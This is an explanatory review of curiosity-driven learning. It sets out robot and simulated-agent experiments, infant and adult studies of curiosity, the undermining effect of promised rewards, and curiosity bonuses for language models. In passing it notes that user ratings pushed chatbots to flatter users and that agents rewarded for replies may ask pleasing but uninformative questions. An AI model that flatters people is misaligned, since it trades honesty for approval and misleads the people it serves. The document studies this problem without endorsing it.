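Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner published the playground experiment in 2007. In it, a four-legged robot explored an infant's play mat with some toys and an adult robot nearby. The adult robot answered the learner's sounds with sounds of its own and gave no reward, so it was closer to an interesting object than to a teacher, although the review *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) calls it the teacher.

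The learner's reward was learning progress. A single running average of its errors would have been a poor measure of this. Suppose the robot thrashes about, with an average error of 0.9, and then lies still, with an average error of 0.1. The average falls by 0.8 although the robot has learned nothing. The program therefore sorted the robot's experiences into regions of similar situations and actions, split a region once it held enough examples, and compared errors only within a region:

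r_I = average error in this region earlier − average error in this region now

Lying still now earns nothing, because the errors there were already low. Thrashing about earns nothing either if the errors there stay at 0.9.

The robot began with random movements. It then practised one kind of movement at a time, such as biting or batting, without aiming at anything. Next it aimed these movements at objects, whether or not the movement suited the object, and finally it bit the toy it could bite and batted the one it could swing. Nobody had programmed this order, but the designers had supplied the movements and chosen toys to match. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) reports that the abilities of a simulated curious agent also appeared at distinct milestones.

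Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, tested how much a learner's interest in a caregiver depends on the learner's kind of curiosity. Their simulated infant shares a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. If the infant faces something with an arm held straight out for five steps, this counts as pointing and the caregiver starts a game. The caregiver rolls the pink ball to the infant if the infant points at it, throws the green ball around the room if the infant points at that one, and plays hide-and-seek if the infant points at the caregiver. Otherwise the caregiver only watches.

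The infant received no outside reward. Doyle and colleagues compared four kinds of curiosity reward: prediction error, disagreement among the forecasts of ten models, random network distillation as a measure of novelty, and learning progress. They tried two versions of learning progress, one comparing the current model with the model from a fixed number of steps earlier and the other comparing it with a running average of earlier models. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each game started, averaged over three runs:

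| Infant's reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Random network distillation | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, fixed delay | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress, running average | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity alone. A responsive caregiver is hard to predict and makes things happen that the infant could not easily cause alone, so starting a game brings plenty of curiosity reward. The success of random network distillation suggests that the new sights may be enough, since that reward doesn't depend on predicting what the caregiver will do.

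Learning progress did no better here than random actions in one version and worse in the other, although it is favoured in theory because it ignores pure noise. This makes it harder to generalise from the playground, where a form of learning progress led the robot through increasingly complex activities. Starting games is also an imperfect measure of learning, since infants with the fixed-delay version played little but their models still predicted other infants' experiences well.

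Simulated infants rewarded for prediction error often started the rolling game, but then spent most of it knocking the ball between their own arms and hardly played with the caregiver. The ball's path remained hard to predict, so they kept receiving reward. This is the noisy-TV problem, with a toy supplied by the caregiver in place of the TV.

In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues trained infants with only the disagreement reward and varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing, from 1% of episodes to 99%. Infants with a responsive caregiver became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in episodes with games, and only slightly worse in episodes without games. Infants whose caregiver rarely responded mostly explored their own bodies. A responsive caregiver therefore helped curious infants learn, but the experiment included no incurious infants, so it doesn't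 show whether they would have gained just as much.

The infant in these games has found a pose that sets off events, much as the agent in Barto and colleagues' playroom found the light switch. This is very different from a child pointing to show somebody something. The caregiver has no goal for the infant and can't approve of or object to what it does.

### The caregiver as a teacher who demonstrates

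A demonstration can show the learner which results are possible, which is hard to find out by trial and error in a large space. *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) studies this with a simulated robot arm holding a fishing rod. Twenty-five numbers specify each movement, and the result is where the float lands. The robot had to learn to put the float anywhere within reach.

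They chose demonstrations over reward partly because people, like Sophie's teachers, tend to give reward in anticipation and more often for good behaviour than for bad. They also note that reinforcement learning had mostly dealt with one goal at a time, whereas this robot had to learn a range of goals. Thomaz and Breazeal had already combined a human teacher with self-exploration in a physical robot, but with few possible actions and situations and simple measures of novelty and mastery.

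The robot set its own goals. It picked a spot on the water, tried to hit it, and scored its competence from −1 for a complete miss to 0 for a perfect hit. It divided the water into regions and calculated its interest in each from its n most recent goals there:

interest = |sum of the older half − sum of the newer half| / n

If the last four scores in a region were −0.8, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.3, the first two add up to −1.5 and the last two to −0.7, and the interest is 0.2. In a region the robot can't reach, every score is −1 and the interest is 0. The robot usually chose its next goal from regions of high interest. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, the robot also returns to places where it is getting worse. However, a lucky or unlucky streak can look like progress.

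Every 30 movements, the robot received a demonstration. The teacher, one of the researchers, had recorded the demonstrations by moving a physical arm that controlled the simulated one. The robot copied the movement with small variations for a short time, stored the result as a possible goal, and went back to practising alone. Nguyen and Oudeyer compared this robot with robots that moved at random, only practised alone, or only imitated, each making 5,000 movements.

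Practising alone and imitating alone gave similar results, and both were clearly better than random movement. The combination was best, with about half the average error of random movement. The inequality requires these four groups, but Nguyen and Oudeyer tested only whether the combination did best. If random movement has an error of 1 and the combination 0.5, curiosity and demonstrations strengthen each other only if the reductions from each alone add up to less than 0.5. Otherwise, the gains merely add up or partly overlap.

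A further test better supports the stronger claim. Nguyen and Oudeyer enlarged the area in which the robot could set goals by a factor of 10,000, without lengthening its reach. The robot that practised alone had to sample a region before it could tell whether it was making progress there, so it scattered its goals across the whole area and its error rose. The robot with a teacher set its goals around the part it could reach and remained accurate. The demonstrations solved a problem caused by choosing goals by curiosity, and an imitator that sets no goals of its own doesn't have that problem.

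The human demonstrations helped the learner slightly more than a set from other robots that the researchers had picked for reliability, although the learner could not reproduce the human movements as exactly. The human movements were all smooth and similar in shape, which made it easier to generalise from one to the next.

In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018) let a robot decide when to ask for a demonstration and whom to ask. The robot, a simulated arm with one joint, had to learn to throw a ball to various distances and heights, and to place it at various angles. It could practise alone, or it could mimic or emulate any of three simulated teachers, each a stored set of demonstrations, which made seven methods in all. Mimicking meant copying the teacher's movement, and emulating meant trying to get the same result in its own way.

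One teacher was good at throwing and two were good at placing, but the learner misread part of one placing teacher's movements, so mimicking that teacher was useless, while emulating it worked well. The robot estimated its recent progress with each method in each region of possible results, then divided this by a penalty of 1 for practising alone or 2 for using a teacher. If it were progressing by 0.3 with a teacher and by 0.2 alone, the values would be 0.15 and 0.2, so it would favour practising alone.

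After 8,000 movements, the robot had a lower average error across the two skills than robots that kept to a single method. It seldom mimicked the teacher it misread. It also seldom used the throwing teacher, because it learned throwing quickly by itself. It practised alone more and more as its skill grew, though the arbitrary costs helped to produce this shift. The study did not compare it with a robot that switched among the seven methods at random, so some of the advantage may come from having several teachers rather than from choosing well among them.

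In both studies the learner's interest is a form of learning progress. The teacher adds nothing to the reward, so there is no λ to set and the robot can't gain anything by pleasing the teacher. This may be a sounder way of combining curiosity with guidance than adding approval to the reward, but it also means these results don't show that a mixed reward works. The teachers were also cooperative. A bad demonstration wastes some movements, and the robot can then drop the method because it brings no progress.

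### The caregiver as a source of reward

A learner that can ask for help needs somebody willing to answer. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned visual concepts outside the laboratory, by interacting with hundreds of thousands of people on a photo-sharing social network. Because these people were free to ignore it, the agent had to balance how much an answer would teach it against how likely people were to give one.

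Suppose 5% of people would answer a difficult question that yields one bit of information, while 40% would answer a simpler one that yields 0.3 bits. On average, the simpler question yields 0.12 bits per attempt and the difficult one 0.05. An agent that considered only the value of the answer would ask the difficult question and learn less. If it considered only the chance of a reply, it might settle on friendly questions that taught it nothing.

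Rewarding an agent for replies is useful up to a point, but it also encourages the agent to ask questions that people enjoy answering, much as users' ratings encouraged chatbots to flatter. The field experiment was large enough to be good evidence that an agent can learn from people who are free to ignore it. It is weaker evidence about caregivers, because a stranger who answers one question isn't trying to guide the agent's development.

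The closest test of the mixed reward is *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). The researchers trained simulated robots, each with two wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors, to follow commands such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands, of which the researchers used 60 for training and the other 120 for testing.

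An automatic tutor gave the command and a reward if the robot carried it out. Whenever the robot achieved any of the possible goals, the tutor also named that goal, even if it had asked for something else. The full reward was

r = r_E + η r_I + αH

where r_E is the tutor's reward, r_I is the curiosity reward, and H is a bonus for varied, random movement. The weight η corresponds to λ, except that each sense had its own: 0.03 for vision, 1 for touch, 1 for the position of the arm, and 0.3 for the tutor's naming of goals. The robot was therefore curious about what the tutor would say as well as about the objects.

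The curiosity reward measures how much each observation changes the robot's beliefs about its present situation. Caron and colleagues proved that a bonus for information gain fades, but their proof concerns beliefs about how the world works, so it doesn't cover this reward. Each attempt ended as soon as the robot succeeded, so a bonus that didn't fade could have made delaying success worthwhile, like the noisy screen in the earlier example. The fully trained robots carried out their commands quickly, which suggests that the bonus had become small by then.

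After 60,000 attempts, robots with the full curiosity reward carried out 85.1% of the commands they had not trained on, compared with 41% for robots without it. Robots with no curiosity reward reached 80.8% after 120,000 attempts. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training needed but had much less effect on the robots' eventual success rate. The variety of commands mattered at least as much, since robots carried out only 29% of untrained commands when the vocabulary allowed 48 commands instead of 180.

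A third group was curious about sight, touch and the arm but not about the tutor's words, and its results fell between those of the other two groups. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that curiosity can make guidance more useful. A robot that tries many things gives the tutor more to name, and it can learn language from each name even when it has failed to do what it was told. But all the robots had the same tutor, and no group went without naming or without reward, so the experiment can't show that the tutor helped curious robots more than incurious ones.

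Halfway through training, the curious robots often did things unrelated to the command. In OIST's news article about the study, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, Tinker says that the robots knocked objects over although no task required it, and that this play helped them learn faster. That is plausible, but the evidence for play is a video, and Tinker and colleagues don't report how often such behaviour occurred with and without curiosity. Some of the behaviour may have been mistakes by half-trained robots or a result of the bonus for random movement.

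The robots also resembled children in how they learned exceptions to a rule. Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, and nine of ten robots did well on these exceptions at first, got worse as they learned the general rule, and then recovered. Children go through a similar phase when they say "goed" after they have already been saying "went". But the experiment did not vary curiosity, and neural networks without a curiosity reward had shown the same pattern decades earlier, so the resemblance is no evidence that children learn from a mixture of curiosity and outside reward.

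Tinker and colleagues say the likeness to infant development is limited. Their robot began with full three-part commands, whereas infants spend months moving, looking and interacting with people before they say much, and then start with single words. The tutor never simplified a task, and the robot could not ask for help. The tutor also did not react when an object toppled. A parent would probably object to some of this play, and a tutor that did so would put r_E in direct conflict with r_I.

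## Experiments on reward and curiosity in children and adults

The comparison with children supports the formula r = r_E + λ r_I only if human curiosity works like one of the machine versions and combines with outside reward by addition. Psychologists have studied how curiosity works and how it combines with outside reward for decades, mostly without that formula in mind.

### Infants who look for an explanation

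Gopnik (1998), in *Explanation as Orgasm*, proposed that people have a drive to explain things, and that the pleasure of finding an explanation gets children to build theories of how the world works, much as orgasm gets animals to reproduce. Gopnik calls the unease of a puzzle "hmm" and the pleasure of solving it "aha". In terms of the mixed reward, the "aha" is an intrinsic reward that comes with the answer rather than the surprise. A false explanation may bring as much satisfaction as a true one.

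Babies can't describe an "aha" moment, so the evidence comes from their behavior. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 110 eleven-month-olds either an ordinary event or one that looked impossible. In one version, a toy car rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top the infant could see. When the experimenter lifted the screen, the car was either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through.

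The experimenter then taught the infants that the object made a sound, such as a squeak. Infants who had seen the impossible event learned which object made the sound, while those who had seen the ordinary event showed no sign of learning this. The surprise did not help infants learn about a different object that appeared immediately afterwards, so it had not simply made them more alert.

In a final experiment, 40 infants could play for a minute with the object from the event and with a new toy. After an impossible event, they preferred the object from the event. Infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float in mid-air tended to drop it. Stahl and Feigenson regard this as a simple form of hypothesis testing. Each group had only ten infants, and the comparison for dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), although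 the overall difference in pattern was clear (p = 0.004).

An agent with a count-based bonus would have picked up the new toy. Prediction-error reward fits better, because the familiar toy had just defied a prediction, but a later experiment shows where it falls short too. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, repeated the event with the ramp and then turned the wall round so that infants could see its front. For some infants the wall was solid. For others it had a hole big enough for the toy to fit through. The infants then had 30 seconds with the familiar toy and a new one:

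| What the infants saw | Infants | Extra seconds spent on the familiar toy |
|---|---|---|
| Toy stopped by the wall | 22 | 0.1 |
| Toy beyond a solid wall | 24 | 3.8 |
| Toy beyond a wall with a hole | 20 | −1.6 |
| The same again, with new infants | 20 | −0.1 |

Infants who saw the toy beyond the wall preferred it, unless they then saw the hole that explained how it got there. Both groups had the same reason to be surprised, but the infants who saw the hole had nothing left to work out. A reward for information gain or learning progress would drop at that point, as the infants' interest did.

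The effect was marginal in the replication (p = 0.05). Infants who looked longer at the hole paid more attention to the new toy afterward, which supports the idea that they had understood what they had seen. However, looking time accounted for only 13% of the variation between infants. Developmental psychologists still disagree about whether distinctive visual features alone could make infants look longer at such events, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*.

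### Neither too predictable nor too surprising

Infants do not always favour what surprises them most. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed infants of seven and eight months 42 animated displays, each with a screen that rose and fell repeatedly in front of a toy. The toy was there on some occasions and missing on others, with a probability that differed between displays. A statistical model used what the infant had seen so far to estimate the probability p of the next outcome, and the researchers measured how surprising that outcome was in bits:

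surprise = −log₂ p

Infants were most likely to look away when the next outcome was either very predictable or very surprising. They were most likely to keep watching when it carried about 1.25 bits of information, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.42. For comparison, an outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3.

The effect was small and barely significant in this experiment (p = 0.049), but it was stronger in a second one, in which toys popped up from three boxes. An agent with a prediction-error reward would instead keep watching the least predictable box. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that children who followed surprise alone could also get stuck on random events, such as raindrops. Children therefore seem partly able to avoid the noisy-TV problem.

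Kidd and colleagues' infants looked away from very surprising events, whereas Stahl and Feigenson's were drawn to them. Infants may take a toy passing through a wall as a sign that there is something specific to learn, and a box with erratic contents as a sign that there isn't, but neither experiment tests this. Kidd and colleagues also measured attention, not learning, so their infants may have been following their own progress in learning or just avoiding events that took too much effort to process.

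### People who follow their own progress

A direct test of learning progress needs people who can choose what to practise. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 adults in an online game. Players guessed which of two foods each monster liked, and the monsters came from four families. In the easiest family, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined their taste. In the second, they varied in two features but only one mattered, and in the third, both mattered. In the fourth, the right answer was random, so there was nothing to learn, as with the noisy television.

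After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players chose freely for 250 rounds. Ten and colleagues described each player's choices with a formula for the value of a family:

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the player's recent success rate over 15 rounds, and LP is how much that rate changed between the earlier and later of those rounds. The weights show what the player cared about. For example, a negative w_PC means the player preferred families where they made many mistakes. For more than 70% of players, the formula with both terms described their choices better than a formula with only one.

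Of the players who mainly followed their progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong. The second group did worse partly because they spent more time on the random family. The theory of learning progress predicts this result, but Ten and colleagues grouped players by their choices rather than assigning them to groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

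Half of the players also had an outside goal. The instructions told them to learn as much as possible about all four families and announced a test at the end. Everyone received one dollar whatever they did. The goal helped some players and misled others:

| | Told to learn | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Free choices spent on the random family | 37% | 23% |
| Free choices spent on the easiest family | 21% | 33% |
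| Players who mastered all three learnable families | 45% | 28% |

The average weight on success changed from 0.26 without the instruction to −0.23 with it, while the average weight on progress hardly changed. The goal therefore made people seek out what they found difficult, including a family that nobody could learn, without changing their sensitivity to their own progress. A mixed reward could imitate this if r_E rewarded practice in weak subjects, so the result doesn't rule out adding the two rewards. Ten and colleagues suggest that the goal helped more than payment might have because it left players free to decide how to reach it.

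The same tendency appears in young children. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children could switch to another character at any time. They tended to choose characters that were newer to them and that offered more learning progress, and children with a stronger interest in learning progress learned better. Together with the adult results, this is the best evidence that a formula designed for curious machines also describes part of human curiosity. But players chose among a few activities that the researchers supplied, and much of a child's curiosity goes into finding activities.

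### Curiosity about a particular question

Ady and colleagues argue that wanting to know one particular thing, such as how a novel ends, leads people to make a plan. They cite a field experiment in which more people took the stairs when researchers put a trivia question next to a lift and the answer in the stairwell. The desire to know can also lapse when attention moves elsewhere. In another experiment they cite, people did more to get the solution to a puzzle they had failed to solve when researchers offered it immediately rather than 24 hours later.

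Ady and colleagues found little direct evidence that curiosity stops when it is satisfied. The main example is a 2019 experiment by Wiggin and colleagues, who showed all participants a blurred picture and then showed only some of them the clear version. Those who did not see the clear version reported stronger curiosity. The finding that infants lost interest after seeing the hole in the wall also suggests that curiosity stops once it is satisfied.

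A rat that gets food by pressing a lever will press it again, and an agent whose curiosity bonus never fades will likewise repeat what earned the bonus. A person's curiosity about a question, by contrast, ends once they have the answer. The contrast is weaker for bonuses that fade, since information gain also falls to zero once the agent has its answer. Even then, an agent receives its bonus only after reaching a new state, so it learns to go back there, while a curious person is drawn to something they haven't yet seen.

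Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, built a small agent that behaves more like the person. It lives in a grid of 11 × 11 squares and never receives any reward. When it visits the central square, a program picks a target square near the top at random and gives the agent a temporary value function, V_c, that leads it there. V_c is zero at the target and negative elsewhere, and it disappears when the agent arrives. The agent also has a lasting value function, V, which it adjusts after each step from square x to square x′ in proportion to

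δ = R + γV(x′) − [V(x) + V_c(x)]

Suppose V is still zero everywhere and V_c is −5 at the central square. Since R is also zero, δ is 5 there, so the agent learns to value that square more. At the target, V_c is zero, so δ is zero. After 5,000 steps, the places where the agent found answers had gained little value, but it had learned to return to the place where its curiosity arises, much as a keen reader returns to the bookshop rather than to the last page of a book.

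This shows that a reinforcement learning agent can have the pattern, but the researchers decided in advance which square would arouse curiosity and what would satisfy it. A person has to notice what they don't know, which is the hard part. The agent also had no task, so the experiment doesn't show how this kind of curiosity would combine with outside reward.

### Prizes that reduce interest

The best-known evidence on that combination comes from a nursery school. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, studied 51 children aged three to five who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing. Other children drew without any promise and received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest neither expected nor received one.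 One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom among the other toys, with no prizes on offer, and observers recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing:

| Group | Free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 8.6% |
| Surprised with a certificate | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

Children who had drawn for a promised certificate later drew about half as much as the others. Receiving a certificate can't be the cause, because some of the others had received the same one as a surprise. The researchers explained this result, known as the undermining effect, as overjustification. A child who draws to get a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason for drawing, and lose interest when there isn't one.

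Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined the results of 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. They measured how rewards affected the free time people later spent on an activity, using d, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. At d = −0.40, the average rewarded person spends less free time on the activity than about 66% of unrewarded people.

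| Type of reward | Effect on later free time (d) |
|---|---|
| Prize or pay for taking part | −0.40 |
| Prize or pay for finishing | −0.36 |
| Prize or pay for doing well | −0.28 |
| Prize or pay unrelated to the task | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Unexpected prize or pay | 0.01 |
| Praise | +0.33 |

Rewards changed people's reported interest less than their behavior, with effects on reported interest of −0.15 when the reward was for taking part and −0.17 when it was for finishing. Prizes tended to do more harm to children than to college students, and praise helped children less. The effect of praise on free time spent on the task was 0.43 for students but only 0.11 for children, which was not significant.

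Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger argued that rewards undermine interest only under narrow conditions that are easy to avoid. In 1994, Cameron and Pierce had combined 96 experiments and found that rewards did not reduce interest overall. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then analysed 145 studies in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues*. Rewards increased the free time people spent on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, promised prizes reduced that time if they were only loosely tied to how well people did, but not if people had to reach a certain standard to earn them.

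Part of the disagreement is about which tasks to include in the average. Deci and colleagues left dull tasks out of their main analysis because people have no interest in them to lose. Including those tasks makes reward look less harmful overall. Both sides accept the finding by Lepper and colleagues that promising a prize merely for taking part reduces interest in an enjoyable activity. They disagree about rewards for doing well, which are the closest human equivalent of a game score.

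*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014), a later synthesis of 40 years of research on more than 200,000 people, looked at performance instead of free time. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better with or without incentives, but the link was weaker when incentives depended directly on performance. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't show whether incentives reduced anyone's interest, but it suggests that the two kinds of motivation often coexist and that how much one matters depends on the other.

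Experiments on memory also suggest that reward and curiosity do not simply add together. Murayama and Kuhbandner found in 2011 that money helped people remember the answers to boring trivia questions but not to interesting ones. In a review quoted by Ady and colleagues, Gruber and Ranganath cite this study and conclude that "the effects of reward and curiosity are not additive".

### Why a fixed sum cannot lose interest

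Suppose an agent can draw or play with blocks, that drawing brings an intrinsic reward of 1 and blocks bring 0.8, and that λ = 1. A prize of 2 for drawing changes the totals as follows:

| | Drawing | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prize | 1 | 0.8 |
| While the prize is on offer | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.8 |
| After the prize has gone | 1 | 0.8 |

The agent prefers drawing throughout. If its estimate of the value of drawing is still close to 3 when the prize is withdrawn, it will draw more than it did before the prize until the estimate has fallen. The estimate then settles at 1, where it would have been without the prize, because nothing in the sum lowers it further.

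Even in a fixed sum, r_E can reduce later curiosity if the intrinsic reward fades with practice and the prize makes the agent practise more. With a bonus of 1/√n, an agent that has drawn 25 pictures gets 0.2 for the next one, while an agent that has drawn 100 because of a prize gets 0.1. But extra practice can't explain the nursery result, because the children all had the same short drawing session and those who received a surprise certificate stayed interested.

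To reproduce the effect, a model needs a weight that depends on the learner's history, h:

r = r_E + λ(h) r_I

If the promised prize reduces λ for drawing from 1 to 0.5, drawing is worth 0.5 afterwards and the agent switches to the blocks. The history has to record whether the reward was promised beforehand as well as its amount, because children who were promised a certificate behaved differently from those who received the same certificate as a surprise. It also has to distinguish prizes from praise, which does no measurable harm and may increase interest.

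Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why λ might change in this way. Deci and Ryan hold that people dislike feeling controlled and like feeling competent. A promised prize can make them feel controlled, while sincere praise tells them that they are good at something. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in 2003 that an offer of reward carries information, because people who offer one may know that the task is unpleasant. Suppose a child thinks there is a 30% chance that a new activity is dull, and believes that adults offer prizes for 60% of dull activities and 20% of enjoyable ones. After an offer, the probability that the activity is dull is

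(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

This explanation suits unfamiliar activities better than drawing with felt-tip pens, which the children had already tried and liked. It assumes that people take a reward as evidence of what the person giving it knows or wants. Ho and colleagues used virtual dogs to test a similar idea, that praise works as a message.

With a fixed sum of outside reward and curiosity reward, the outside reward can't undermine the curiosity reward. Designers may want this, since an agent that stopped exploring whenever it scored points would be a problem. The undermining effect in children is therefore not a reason to avoid the sum, but it does make children poor evidence for it, because in children outside reward can change the value of the curiosity reward.

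However, much of what caregivers give children is approval, and the experiments find no loss of interest from praise. Approval signals used as r_E may therefore pose little danger of crowding out curiosity. Still, a sum with a fixed λ accounts for neither a fall in interest after a prize nor any rise after praise.

### Lessons that narrow exploration

An adult can reduce a child's exploration without giving any reward. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschool children a toy made of tubes, one of which squeaked. The toy also had a hidden light, a mirror and a part that played music. With some children, the experimenter acted as a teacher and demonstrated the squeak. With others, she began the same lesson but broke it off, set off the squeak as if by accident, or demonstrated nothing.

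Children who received the full lesson concentrated almost entirely on the squeak, while the others explored more widely. In a second experiment, children also limited their play after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after watching the experimenter teach an adult.

Bonawitz and colleagues regard the children's behaviour as a reasonable inference. A teacher who knows the toy and shows one function has given some evidence that there aren't any others. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy does or doesn't have more functions, and expects a teacher to show any others 80% of the time. After a lesson with only the squeak, the chance that the toy does more is

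(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

If the teacher is called away mid-lesson, the functions not yet shown mean little, and the chance stays near 0.5. The same is true when the lesson is for an adult, who may already know the rest.

The lesson lowers what the child expects to gain from exploring, so in the mixed reward it would affect r_I and not r_E. It would have this effect only in an agent that reasons about why the teacher stopped. An agent that counts visits would press every button it had not yet pressed, even after the lesson. The extra presses can help when the teacher has left something out, but otherwise they waste time.

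Adults can also change what infants find surprising. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it with a surprised or an unsurprised face before showing it to the infant. After the unsurprised face, infants looked longer at an improbable colour than at a probable one, as they usually do. After the surprised face, this pattern disappeared or reversed. The infants had apparently used the adult's expression to revise their expectations. An approval signal in the mixed reward doesn't change an agent's expectations this way, because the agent treats it as reward to maximise.

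### Children and agents in the same mazes

Most of these comparisons use children from one experiment and agents from another. Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, proposed testing both in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional virtual mazes built for training agents. Children moved through the mazes using a controller that allowed the same four movements an agent would have.

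In the first experiment, four- and five-year-olds explored a maze freely and then had to find a sweet in a maze with the same layout. The children who had seen most of the maze, about 71% of it, needed 66 steps on average to find the sweet, while those who had seen only 22% needed 95. The children chose how much to explore, so the difference may partly reflect skill with the controller. Exploring more showed no benefit in a third round, in which the direct route to the sweet was blocked.

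Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with a simple search routine that follows each path to its end and then returns to the latest turning it has not tried. The children's choices at junctions matched the routine's 90% of the time when they were exploring freely and 96% when they were looking for the sweet. Kosoy and colleagues expected that most learning agents would not search so systematically, but reported no runs with such agents.

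The second experiment is closer to the mixed reward. Children aged four to six explored a maze. For some, a trail of apples led to the goal, much as designers give an agent frequent small rewards, while others had no apples. The trail made children explore less, as it would an agent. Kosoy and colleagues had predicted that these children would then do worse when the familiar route was blocked, but in the early data they did not. The study was still under way and doesn't explain why.

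Later studies included learning agents. *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues, 2023) used Crafter, an open-ended game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. In people, exploration correlated with the variety of situations they reached, the information they gained and their empowerment, or control over what came next. Agents with curiosity rewards did not consistently show these relationships, although their rewards approximated some of the same quantities. In a preliminary analysis, children who talked more about goals also had higher empowerment.

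*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy and colleagues, 2022) asked children and agents to find out which blocks set off a virtual machine. The children's exploration differed significantly from the strategy that would gain the most information. A reward can therefore roughly describe what people gain by exploring even when it isn't the rule they follow, and an agent given that reward may still explore differently from them.

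### Where the comparison with children fails

The most serious mismatch with children's behavior is that the mixed reward, r_E + λ r_I, keeps outside reward and curiosity separate until it adds them. In children, outside events can change curiosity itself. A promised prize can lower a child's interest, a lesson can persuade the child that there is nothing more to find, and an adult's face can change what the child treats as surprising. An agent could be made to respond in these ways, but changing λ would not be enough, because the agent would need a model of what the other person knows and intends.

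The match is better for r_I, because adults and four-year-olds tend to prefer activities in which they are improving. The designer of an agent still has to choose a formula for r_I, and the human evidence supports some formulas more than others. It is evidence against rewarding raw prediction error, because neither the infants who looked away from erratic boxes nor those who accepted the hole in the wall seem to have been seeking it.

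Children in these experiments also get far less experience than agents do. Kosoy and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure children's learning over a handful of trials and curious agents' learning over millions of steps. A child who bangs a toy for a minute and loses interest stops before a badly chosen bonus would cause harm. Experiments with children can therefore show what first attracts a curious learner, but they can't show that an agent could safely go on maximising it.

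## Trials with language models

Researchers have returned to adding a curiosity bonus to outside reward, this time to keep language models trying different kinds of answers. Game-playing agents needed the bonus because they rarely scored. A language model often gets some reward from the start, either from a model of people's preferences or from a program that checks answers, but training tends to make its answers more alike. Once some kinds of answers score well, the model stops producing others that might have scored better or suited a different user.

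In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe writing in terms of states and actions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and the discount factor γ is usually 1. The next state is always the old text with the new token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. A model that only writes therefore has no outside source of noise like the noisy television, but it can produce its own noise by writing random text.

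Narrowing can happen even when the checking program is fair. Suppose a model can solve a type of problem by two correct methods and uses the second 5% of the time. If training samples four answers per question, 81% of these groups won't contain the second method. A correct answer in such a group makes the model more likely to use the first method and less likely to use the second.

### What can count as new in a text

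Unlikely wording is the easiest kind of novelty to measure. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the T tokens it wrote, the perplexity of the text is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T)/T)

A text has a perplexity of 2 if each of its tokens had a probability of one half, and 10 if each had a probability of one tenth. Other methods compare a text's word sequences or meaning with those of earlier texts and reward rare content. A program can also train several estimators to predict how well an unfinished answer will score, and reward the model where their predictions disagree. If the model acts in an environment, such as a game or a phone, novelty can depend on what it observes there.

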